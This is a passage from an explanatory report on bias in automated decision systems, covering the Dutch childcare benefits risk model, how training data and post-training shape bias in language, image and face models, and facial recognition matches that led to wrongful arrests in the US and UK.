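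The two sources of harm, the model and the CAF inquiries, were partly connected. In 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that CAF inquiries did not use the model. It corrected the statement in 2022, after discovering that a team involved in starting such inquiries had seen the risk scores. According to Dienst Toeslagen, the accounting firm PwC later found that this wider use had not led directly to reduced or cancelled benefits.

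Dienst Toeslagen also compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated the first group more harshly. Staff telephoned someone about 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for documents, staff sent a reminder to 32% of those selected by the model and 7% of the comparison group. Two outside professors checked the method, but the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The study also did not assess whether the right people had been selected. It supports the view that the rules were harsh for everyone who was checked, but the model may still have selected the wrong people for checks.

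The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are also officially recognised victims of the scandal. Amnesty International reported that 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021. Unless the records are badly incomplete, most victims were harmed by some other check. A better model, or no model, would have spared some families, but most would still have faced the same rules.

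### Calls to stop profiling in 2026

The scandal is still affecting policy. On 7 May 2026 the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) published *Principes voor profilering*, a report on how the government uses data to select people for checks. Its main recommendation, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), is to end current uses of such profiling and restrict new ones. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes this as a temporary halt to profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place.

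The commission also relied on a more recent case, in which DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents really did. Delta's *Commission*, an article in the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, reports that the students scrutinized were mainly from migrant backgrounds. After two such scandals, the commission wants the government to show that profiling works and does no harm before using it, instead of waiting for victims to prove the opposite. It accepts that a halt would seriously disrupt the agencies concerned.

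The childcare figures give some support to this position, but they also show that a large disparity could remain after a ban on models if agencies instead used a simple rule about large payments or relied on officials' own suspicions. Random checks would avoid this disparity, but agencies would check more people who have done nothing wrong. Random checks would also produce the unselected records that evaluators need to test any later model. Other authorities are trying to improve their models instead, as Amsterdam did with welfare applications, and border agencies continue to apply risk profiles to air passengers.

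Outsiders cannot make these comparisons unless agencies publish results by group. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates for any group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

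The word "directly" leaves much unresolved. The department is expanding its reviews of claims "at risk of being incorrect", and the answer does not explain how it identifies them. This is not evidence that the department uses a biased model, but the answer is worth checking against its records, because the Dutch finance ministry had to correct its own assurance that CAF inquiries did not use the risk model.

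## Tracing bias to text and images collected from the internet

The Dutch benefits model learned from decisions that officials had recorded, whereas language and image models learn mostly from text and pictures that people posted online for other reasons. A common explanation for their bias is that prejudice affects what people write and which pictures they choose, and models learn and reproduce these patterns. Researchers have often found similar prejudiced patterns in the data and the models, but they have much more rarely changed the data and checked whether the model changed too.

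### How predicting words produces associations

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, so the real next word serves as the label. Suppose "she" follows "the nurse said that" 80 times in the training text, and "he" follows it 20 times. If nothing else in the sentence helps, the model minimizes its average error by giving "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20%. The model then links nurses with women, although nobody intended it to.

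Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar internal descriptions in a language model, because similar descriptions help the model predict the same neighbouring words. The simplest version is a word embedding, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers called a vector. GloVe, a widely used embedding, gives each word 300 numbers, derived from counts of which words appear within ten words of each other in 840 billion words of web text.

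In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested GloVe for human prejudices. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair one group of words with another. In place of reaction time they used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The association score of a word *w* with two sets of words, *A* and *B*, is

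score = (mean cosine between *w* and the words in *A*) − (mean cosine between *w* and the words in *B*).

Here is an invented example with only two numbers per word, which count how often the word appears near "wedding" and near "prison".

| Word | Near "wedding" | Near "prison" |
|---|---|---|
| joy (pleasant) | 10 | 0 |
| love (pleasant) | 8 | 6 |
| agony (unpleasant) | 0 | 10 |
| awful (unpleasant) | 6 | 8 |
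| Emily | 10 | 0 |
| Lakisha | 8 | 6 |

Every vector here has a length of 10, so the cosine is the sum of the two products divided by 100. For "Lakisha" and "awful" it is (8 × 6 + 6 × 8) ÷ 100 = 0.96. The scores are

Emily: (1.0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 − (0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

Lakisha: (0.8 + 1.0) ÷ 2 − (0.6 + 0.96) ÷ 2 = 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12.

"Emily" has the higher score, but the two names are equally close to the pleasant words, and both are closer to those than to the unpleasant ones. Real embeddings can produce the same result. *ML-EAT* (2024) re-examined the finding that GloVe associates young people's names with pleasantness more than old people's names, and found that both sets were associated with pleasantness. A large gap between two groups therefore doesn't show that the model links either group with something bad.

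Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested. They measured the gap between two groups of words in standard deviations, with a maximum of 2. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with a gap of 1.50, and White-coded names more strongly than Black-coded names, with a gap of 1.41. For the names from the Boston and Chicago hiring experiment, the racial gap was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The largest gap, 1.81, was between men's and women's names on words about careers and family. The researchers left out some Black-coded names that were too rare in the text.

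Some of these associations reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that job in the United States. A model trained only on accurate, neutral reports would probably learn much of this pattern too. No such fact could make one group's names more pleasant than another's, so the results for names are better evidence that the model absorbed prejudice.

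Finding an association in a model also does not show whether the model would reject a job applicant. That needs a separate test, such as the paired audit. In the first version of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) assumed that a name's closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview.

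### Photographs and their captions

Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learn from pictures and their captions by turning each into a vector. Training increases the cosine between the vectors for a picture and its own caption and reduces it for mismatched pairs. If most photographs captioned "sailor" show men, the vector for "sailor" moves towards the vectors for pictures of men. Suppose it ends up at (1, 0), and the average vector is (0.8, 0.6) for photographs of men and (0.6, 0.8) for photographs of women. The cosine with "sailor" is then 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, a bias of 0.2 towards men.

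Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers mostly study LAION, a public collection of links to web images and their captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the version with 400 million image-caption pairs. They then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words about crime. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole collection. By the same measure, people labeled Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often, Black people 51% and Latino people 19%, while people labeled white or East Asian each appeared 22% less often.

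A caption with a crime word does not necessarily accuse the person in the picture, who may be a victim, a police officer or an actor. During training, the model receives a face and the word "murder" together, with no further information about why they were paired. The ethnicity labels are also uncertain, although the software agreed with human judges nearly as well as the judges agreed with each other.

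Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with models trained on it or on similar data. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, they calculated the share of women among the images captioned with that word and measured how strongly each model linked the word with women. They tested several versions of CLIP and two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. The share of women in the data predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' sex bias across words. The equivalent test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

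This is strong evidence that the models learn sex stereotypes from captions. The 60% to 70% figure measures how well the data predict which words the models associate more with women, not how much of the bias would disappear if the captions were balanced. For example, a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still fit the prediction perfectly.

Audits of this kind can also pick up bias from their own tools. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, examined about 80,000 faces from LAION's larger collection and found anger linked with men and happiness with women. They estimated sex with two programs, and the pattern appeared with both. But they used only one program to classify facial expressions, and its accuracy was 66% on its own test images. If that program tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, the audit would find the stereotype even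 in photographs where men and women had the same expressions. Both sex-estimation programs classified most faces as male, though the share was about 60% with one and over 70% with the other.

### "Criminal" labels as the dataset grew

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. They used studio photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. Each model matched every photograph to the closest of eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. The table gives the share of men whom three of the models labelled "criminal". ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three.

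| Men labelled "criminal" | ViT-L-14, 400M | ViT-L-14, 2B | ViT-B-32, 400M | ViT-B-32, 2B | ViT-B-16, 400M | ViT-B-16, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 77% | 99% | 80% | 89% | 49% |
| Latino | 2% | 71% | 98% | 51% | 84% | 38% |
| White | 8% | 61% | 89% | 33% | 63% | 27% |
| Asian | 0% | 29% | 89% | 10% | 42% | 10% |

When trained on more data, the large model labelled far more men "criminal", with the share rising by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In the two smaller models, the share fell for every group of men. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study with the claim that a larger dataset makes a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but this was true only of the large model, and the study tested only one model of that size.

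More training data widened the gap between the percentages of Black and white men labelled "criminal" in two of the three model designs. The gap grew from 4 percentage points to 16 in ViT-L-14. In ViT-B-32 it grew from 10 to 46, even though fewer men of both groups were labelled "criminal". In ViT-B-16 it narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23.

The large model's increase also depends on the choice of labels. For Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points on the study's measure of change, while "suspicious person" lost 65 and "human being" barely changed. The model trained on less data had already given most of these men a different insulting label. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse such results. They argue that the result is still significant because it came from ordinary choices and very easy photographs.

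Birhane and colleagues attribute the change to the larger dataset, but LAION's makers, who discarded pairs whose captions matched the picture poorly, also filtered that dataset less strictly. Birhane and colleagues say that training batch size and the number of passes through the data probably influenced the results too. The model's design clearly mattered as well, since the three models labelled 12%, 99% and 89% of Black men "criminal" after training on the same 400 million pairs.

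An earlier audit by some of the same researchers, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), offered a possible reason for the increase. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the audit found that hateful and stereotyped text was nearly 12% more common in the larger collection. This fits the results for the large model but not for the smaller models, which learned from the same captions and showed a decrease. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that size had a more regular effect. The more data a CLIP model was trained on, the more closely its first impressions of faces resembled those of humans.

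### How a model exaggerates a pattern

A model can be more biased than the data it was trained on. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites Zhao and colleagues (2017), who trained a model to describe what people in photographs were doing. About 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs were women. In new photographs, the model described about 84% of the people cooking as women.

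A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data without any other source of prejudice. Suppose 67 of 100 new photographs of cooks show women, and in half of the photographs the person's sex is hard to make out. The model labels the clear half correctly, as about 33 women and 17 men. In the unclear half, it makes the fewest errors by labeling everyone a woman, because most cooks in its training data are women. It therefore labels about 83 of the 100 cooks as women. A model that could make out the person's sex in more of the photographs would exaggerate less, even with the same training data.

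Language models exaggerate in a similar way when they always choose the most likely word. A model that gives "she" a probability of 60% after "the nurse said that" will write "she" every time if its temperature is zero. Compressing the data can also strengthen an association. Caliskan and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, raw counts of neighbouring words gave much weaker results than embeddings, which compress millions of counts into 300 numbers.

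### Filters that remove minority speech

Before training, developers use automatic filters to remove spam, badly written pages and abuse from the text they collect, and these filters can misclassify dialect as any of the three. A quality filter that selects for text resembling an encyclopaedia will rate informal language low. An abuse filter may remove words that are friendly within one community but insulting outside it.

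*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues on African American Language, the variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The research found that such filters removed this dialect disproportionately, and that it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. The low share alone does not show how much the filters removed, because the dialect was already underrepresented before filtering. If the dialect made up 1% of the documents collected, and a filter deleted 30% of the dialect documents but only 10% of the others, the dialect's share would fall to about 0.8%. An evaluator would need the documents from before and after filtering to tell how much of the low share the filter caused.

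Filtering out a group's writing affects what a model learns about the group as well as how well it processes the group's speech. If filters delete more of what Black Americans write than of what others write about them, a larger share of the remaining text about Black Americans comes from other people. A filter intended to reduce prejudice could therefore make the model's portrayal of them more one-sided.

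### Stereotypes that appear only in indirect tests

Many language models refuse to endorse a stereotype when asked about it directly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether the stereotype still affects the models' answers when nobody mentions race. They adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge recordings of the same message in two dialects. They gave the models messages in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the writer.

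The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs than standard English. When given only something the defendant in a criminal case had said, they convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of standard English about 62%. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty about 28% of the time for the first group and 23% for the second. Courts don't decide cases this way, so these figures show that dialect can influence a model's judgment but don't measure how many real decisions it changes.

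The same models were much more positive when the prompt named African Americans openly than when dialect served as a proxy for race. Haq and Saldías report that this contrast was greatest in the newer models, such as GPT-4, which companies had trained further on human ratings of their answers.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast, measured with a word test. The researchers gave a model two names or groups and asked it to assign each word in a list to one of them. The score is the share of positive words assigned to one group, plus the share of negative words assigned to the other, minus 1. An even split scores 0, and a model that gives all the positive words to the first group and all the negative words to the second scores 1. If a model gives 7 of 10 positive words to a White-coded name and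 8 of 10 negative words to a Black-coded name, the score is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5.

According to Haq and Saldías, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus showed little or no bias on standard direct tests but significant bias on this test, most of all for race. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues also asked models to decide which of two people should do which of two tasks, and the word scores helped predict these decisions. Because both tests force a choice, a model that only slightly favours one name may choose it for every word and score close to 1. The score therefore indicates the direction of a bias better than its strength.

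### Tests on newer models

The hidden associations persisted after 2024. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the word test to seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. Direct questions revealed no bias, but in most cases the models assigned negative words to "transgender" and positive ones to "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the dialect test on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and paid workers' translations of them into standard English. The models rated each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. On average, they rated the standard English texts more favorably. The difference was largest for being articulate, at about 0.6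 to 0.7 standard deviations, and there was hardly any for determination. Some of the gap may come from the translations, because paid workers are likely to write more formally than the people who posted the tweets.

The differences mostly grew when the models rated both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's were about 52% larger on average. By contrast, side-by-side ranking produced no detectable effect of names in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests. Those tests used newer models, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to race conveyed by dialect.

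Kondapally and colleagues also state that naming the dialect made the bias worse, contrary to Hofmann's finding that model output is more favorable when race is explicit. Their results only partly support this claim. When the models rated one text at a time, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three. It increased the bias mainly in side-by-side ratings. The label also named a dialect rather than a race, so the two studies tested slightly different things.

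The most recent models in these indirect tests date from late 2025. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models on Straattaal, a variety of Dutch spoken mostly by young people in ethnically mixed cities. The models had to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names that either did or did not suggest a migration background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias score of 0.87 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 had 0.80, while a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, showed almost no bias.

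These high scores need a different interpretation from those Bai and colleagues reported. Matching street language with migrant names partly tests knowledge of who speaks it, and a model with better Dutch should score higher. The scores do show that the newest models tested can infer a writer's background from a few words. These models could therefore treat people differently by dialect, but the matching test does not measure whether they do.

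*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models showed less hidden bias about social groups when they worked through a problem before answering, so this kind of reasoning may help. The tests also included ordinary words that tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant things, such as "cause", which often comes before something unpleasant. Without the extra reasoning, the models paired these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones as expected. These associations come from the same kind of word pattern as those about people, but they contain no prejudice.

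### What post-training hides, removes or reverses

The associations described so far come mainly from pretraining. Post-training can stop a model from expressing an association without removing it. Hofmann's study suggests this, because the stereotype returned when prompts used dialect instead of naming race.

Haq and Saldías found related behaviour in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more requests when the user began with "I'm Black Male", but almost none when the instruction was written in African American English. They answered the dialect versions more directly, with more negative content on politics and religion. Safety training had apparently taught the models to react to certain words about identity. The dialect instructions were artificial, with openings such as "Yo, I'ma need some help", so the results may differ for real speakers.

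Post-training may also remove or reverse a bias in decisions, which Gao and colleagues suggest as an explanation for why newer models favour Black-coded names in hiring. It can also add bias through the reward model, a program that rates possible answers and that developers often use to guide this stage. Research by Mire and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often scored mainstream English higher. A language model trained to get high ratings from such a program would learn to avoid the dialect, even if its pretraining data had no bias against any dialect.

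A tester can distinguish these effects by asking a model the same questions, in both direct and indirect forms, before and after post-training. This is possible because some companies publish both versions. If the bias disappears only from the direct answers, post-training has probably hidden it. If it also disappears from the indirect answers and from decisions that use other clues, such as names, post-training has more likely removed it.

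### Balancing the faces

With face recognition, researchers can test more directly whether bias comes from the training data, because they can train these systems repeatedly. If the systems make more errors on women or Black people because the training photographs include too few of them, balancing the photographs should close the gap.

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested whether the ratio of men to women in training data explains why face recognition is less accurate for women. They trained 42 models, using two photo collections, three training methods and seven ratios of men to women. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, but that mixture did not give the best accuracy for either sex. A shortage of women in the training data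 was therefore not the main reason for their higher error rate in these tests.

Balancing training data by race has done more to narrow the gap in face recognition accuracy, but has not closed it. Mei Wang and Weihong Deng built a training set with 7,000 people from each of four groups: white, Black, East Asian and Indian. In their 2020 results, a standard method trained on this set correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person about 96% of the time for white faces and about 94% for Black and East Asian faces. The same method trained on an older collection, in which about 85% of people were white, scored about 92% for white faces, 85% for Black faces and 84% for East Asian faces.

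The gap between white and Black faces shrank from about 7 percentage points to 2. The improvement was smaller in relative terms, with Black faces going from nearly twice as many errors as white faces to about one and a half times as many. The balanced collection was also much larger than the old one, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that training only on Black faces produced less racial bias than training on a balanced set, so equal numbers may not be the right target. Some groups may need more examples than others to reach the same accuracy, perhaps because their photographs differ in quality or variety. The experiments support the view that training data cause part of the racial gap in accuracy, but the number of faces from each group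 does not predict how large that gap will be.

### What would prove the cause

When a model's output shows a prejudiced pattern similar to one in its training data, the data is a plausible but unproven cause. The pattern may have reached the model through post-training or a filter, and the model's design may affect whether the pattern has any effect, as the three CLIP models trained on the same captions illustrate. Accurate records can also produce a disparity if the label is faulty, such as when health costs are used to represent illness.

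The strongest proof comes from retraining the model with only the suspected part of the data changed. The model's design, the amount of data, the length of training and any later stages must stay the same. Each version also needs several runs, because training starts from random numbers and models trained on identical data can differ. If three runs on the original data produce gaps between groups of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8 points, and three on the altered data produce 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, the change in the data accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. If runs on the original data alone ranged from 1 to 5 points, the same averages would be weak evidence.

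Some of the evidence already meets this standard. The experiment with 42 face recognition models varied the ratio of the sexes in the training data while keeping other conditions fixed, and Ceccon and colleagues falsified labels in records about income and crime under similarly fixed conditions. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* introduced a way to estimate how the association score would change if particular documents were removed from the training text. The researchers checked these estimates by removing documents and retraining. The method can identify which documents contribute most to a stereotype, which a comparison of averages cannot.

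Only the largest companies can afford to repeat this experiment with a leading language model, so the evidence about GPT-4 or Claude consists mostly of tests on finished models whose training data are secret. Girrbach and colleagues propose retraining image models on rebalanced data as the next step for ethnicity, where their comparison was inconclusive. A company that blames its product's bias on "the internet" could support the claim by training two small models on its own data, one with the suspected text and one without. The result might not hold at full size, because the effect of more data on the "criminal" label reversed between small and large models. The company would therefore need to try at least two sizes.

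## From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest: how police use the results

Better training data might have prevented some false matches, but a false match leads to an arrest only if people act on it. An analyst has to pick a face from the list of candidates, an investigator has to accept it and, in many US cases, a judge has to sign a warrant. To find out whether the algorithm, the people using it or both caused the harm, an evaluator has to go through the case step by step, asking each time whether the output was wrong and whether an ordinary check would have stopped the case.

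### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, for the theft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match (*Williams v. City of Detroit*). *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the face recognition search from police records and testimony. The allegations about the detective come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), and no trial tested them because the city settled.

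| Step | What happened | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the probe image | The still was dark and taken from an angle, and a baseball cap hid part of the face | A minimum standard for image quality |
| Searching about 49 million photographs | One algorithm ranked an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth of 243. Another left him off its list of 243, and an FBI search returned nobody | Treating the disagreement as a warning |
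| Comparing the faces | The analyst recorded the image as "poor" and eight features, including the hairline, ears and jawline, as obstructed or not visible, but still chose Williams | A second comparison by someone who did not know the first result |
| Supervisor's review | The supervisor approved the choice within four minutes | The same |
| Photo lineup | A security contractor who had seen only the video picked Williams from six photographs | Independent evidence against him, and a witness who had seen the thief |
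| Warrant request | The detective allegedly left out that the contractor had never seen the thief and that the match was to an expired licence | Full disclosure to the magistrate |
| Arrest | Nobody had established where Williams was during the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit | A check of his whereabouts |

Police held Williams for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective decided that he was not the man in the video.

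The algorithm did put an innocent man on the list, but it was set to return either 243 candidates or none, so nearly everyone on any list had to be innocent. It also ranked eight photographs above his, and an analyst passed over them. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said that the technology used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. That rate is unsurprising for a system that returns 243 candidates at once, though it would be terrible for one meant to name a single person. Craig also called the detective's work "sloppy".

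Bias in the algorithm may still have contributed. The complaint cites NIST tests in which two algorithms from Rank One, the company whose software listed Williams, misidentified Black people far more often than white people. A less biased algorithm might have left him off the list, as the second algorithm did. But it also returned 243 candidates, and with the same checks missing, police could have arrested someone else from its list.

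### Why a lineup does not confirm a match

A lineup can provide new evidence if police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance, such as a fingerprint. An innocent suspect would then be no more likely than anyone else to look like the culprit, so if the witness picks the suspect, that is evidence against him. A face search removes that safeguard, because it selects people who resemble the culprit from millions of photographs. The five other people in the lineup will usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does, so an honest witness may well pick the suspect even if he is innocent.

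Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests after lineups tainted in this way. Christopher Gatlin spent more than a year in jail after police in St Louis arrested him in August 2021 over an attack on a security guard. A face search had suggested Gatlin from a poor image of a man whose face was partly covered. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that detectives had steered the injured guard towards Gatlin's photograph. The police lacked a usable image and evidence from another source, and the lineup was run by an officer who knew which photograph was the suspect's.

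When Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, the city already had a rule that a facial recognition match could not be the only basis for an arrest. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and police held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The rule was of little use because the victim had also picked her photograph from a lineup, and police could count that as confirmation even though it was based on the same resemblance as the match.

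One match can also turn into several apparent identifications as police forces pass it on. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of a woman suspected of fraud in Maryland to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The investigator told one county's police that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first case. Nobody checked whether she had been in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail.

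The detectives in that case also compared the photographs and thought the women looked similar. People are often bad at this. A brief by the ACLU (2024) in Woodruff's lawsuit cites an experiment in which David White and colleagues asked people to choose from lists produced by face recognition software. The participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students, but specialist examiners did. A second look therefore helps most when the reviewer is trained and does not know what the first person decided.

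### Alvi Choudhury and the British inspectors

In Britain, an operator checks the list of candidates before passing a match to the investigating officer, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. This check did not stop Hampshire police from arresting Alvi Choudhury at the request of Thames Valley Police, who were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes. This account comes from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* by Gould, the solicitor who is suing the two forces for him, and no court has yet ruled on it.

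The search matched a still from a security camera with a custody photograph of Choudhury that was more than four years old. Police had the photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him before. He had no convictions and lived in Southampton, over 100 miles from the burglary. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the still, but he spent almost 10 hours in custody before police released him. Police might have avoided the arrest by getting a recent photograph and checking where he had been on the day of the burglary.

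The algorithm is a plausible cause here too, since the National Physical Laboratory had found far more false positives for Asian men than for white men. To test this, an evaluator could repeat the search using the same image, with a stricter threshold and with a less biased algorithm. If Choudhury no longer appeared in the results but searches for known offenders still succeeded, the software would have contributed to the error. Either way, the officers were at fault for not questioning the match, because under national guidance a match is only an investigative lead.

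On 11 November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of images taken earlier. According to the passages quoted by Bot Mutiny, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others knew but did not always make enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found blurred probe images, probe images with several faces, and custody photographs that forces should have deleted.

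Police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). In each of those roughly 216,000 searches, someone had to decide whether a candidate was the right person. The inspectors did not estimate how many candidates were wrong. Their "small number of cases" is also an unreliable measure of harm, because police did not always record their use of the technology.

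### The stricter setting that police reversed

The Home Office defends the Police National Database search by saying that trained officers review every result. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found documents that show how much the system depended on this review. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias.

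The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the stricter threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex but had a significantly negative effect on operations.

For every 100 searches, 42 fewer produced a candidate. The decision should have depended on how many of those lost candidates were the right person, but the published figures do not show this. If nearly all were wrong, police were mostly spared wasted enquiries, but if many were right, offenders went unidentified. In the laboratory's test with good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about 7% of true matches. Police often have poor images, so they could have lost a much larger share. Forces could have measured the trade-off by repeating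 searches from solved cases at both settings and counting how often each returned the convicted offender.

Instead, they went back to a setting they knew was biased and relied on officers to catch the extra errors. The later inspection is evidence against relying so heavily on officers. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, attributed the lack of known harm to luck more than design. The Home Office says the replacement algorithm has no statistically significant bias.

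### How many wrongful arrests there have been

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. The arrests run from February 2019 to August 2025. At least 15 cases are publicly known, because the list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

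Counts differ partly because new cases keep emerging. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen in June 2026. Counts also differ in which cases they include. A US count excludes Choudhury, and a count of arrests excludes Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the Metropolitan Police detained for 30 minutes after a live camera in London wrongly flagged him.

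Nobody knows how many cases have stayed hidden. Police in Maryland did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant for Kimberlee Williams. Security staff at a military base in Oklahoma detained her in 2021 after an identity check showed she was wanted in Maryland, but the ACLU did not add her to its list, as the fourteenth person, until 2026. Defendants who never learn of a search cannot challenge it, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of searches and of arrests based on them, which US police do not publish nationally. The fifteen known cases are therefore a minimum, and they do not show how common such arrests are among people the software suggests.

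### What the race of those arrested can show

Most of the people in the known US cases are Black, but the cases don't show how much of this disparity the algorithms caused. The same pattern could arise if police searched mostly for Black suspects, held more photographs of Black people or checked matches with Black people less carefully. Journalists and lawyers may also have looked harder for cases in cities such as Detroit.

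BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that Detroit police submitted 115 facial recognition search requests in 2020 and that all but four of the people sought (96.5%) were Black. Even with an unbiased algorithm, there would be about a 90% chance (0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965) that all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests involved Black people. This assumes that the 2020 mix was typical, that false matches usually involve someone of the same race as the person sought, and that each search was equally likely to end in a wrongful arrest. The race of the three victims is therefore almost no evidence about whether the algorithm is biased. Tests in which the right answer is known provide much stronger evidence.

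The newer cases include several white people, among them Kimberlee Williams. People outside the groups with the highest error rates can therefore also be wrongly arrested if nobody checks the match, although this does not mean that every group faces the same risk.

### Watch lists, camera locations and whom officers scan

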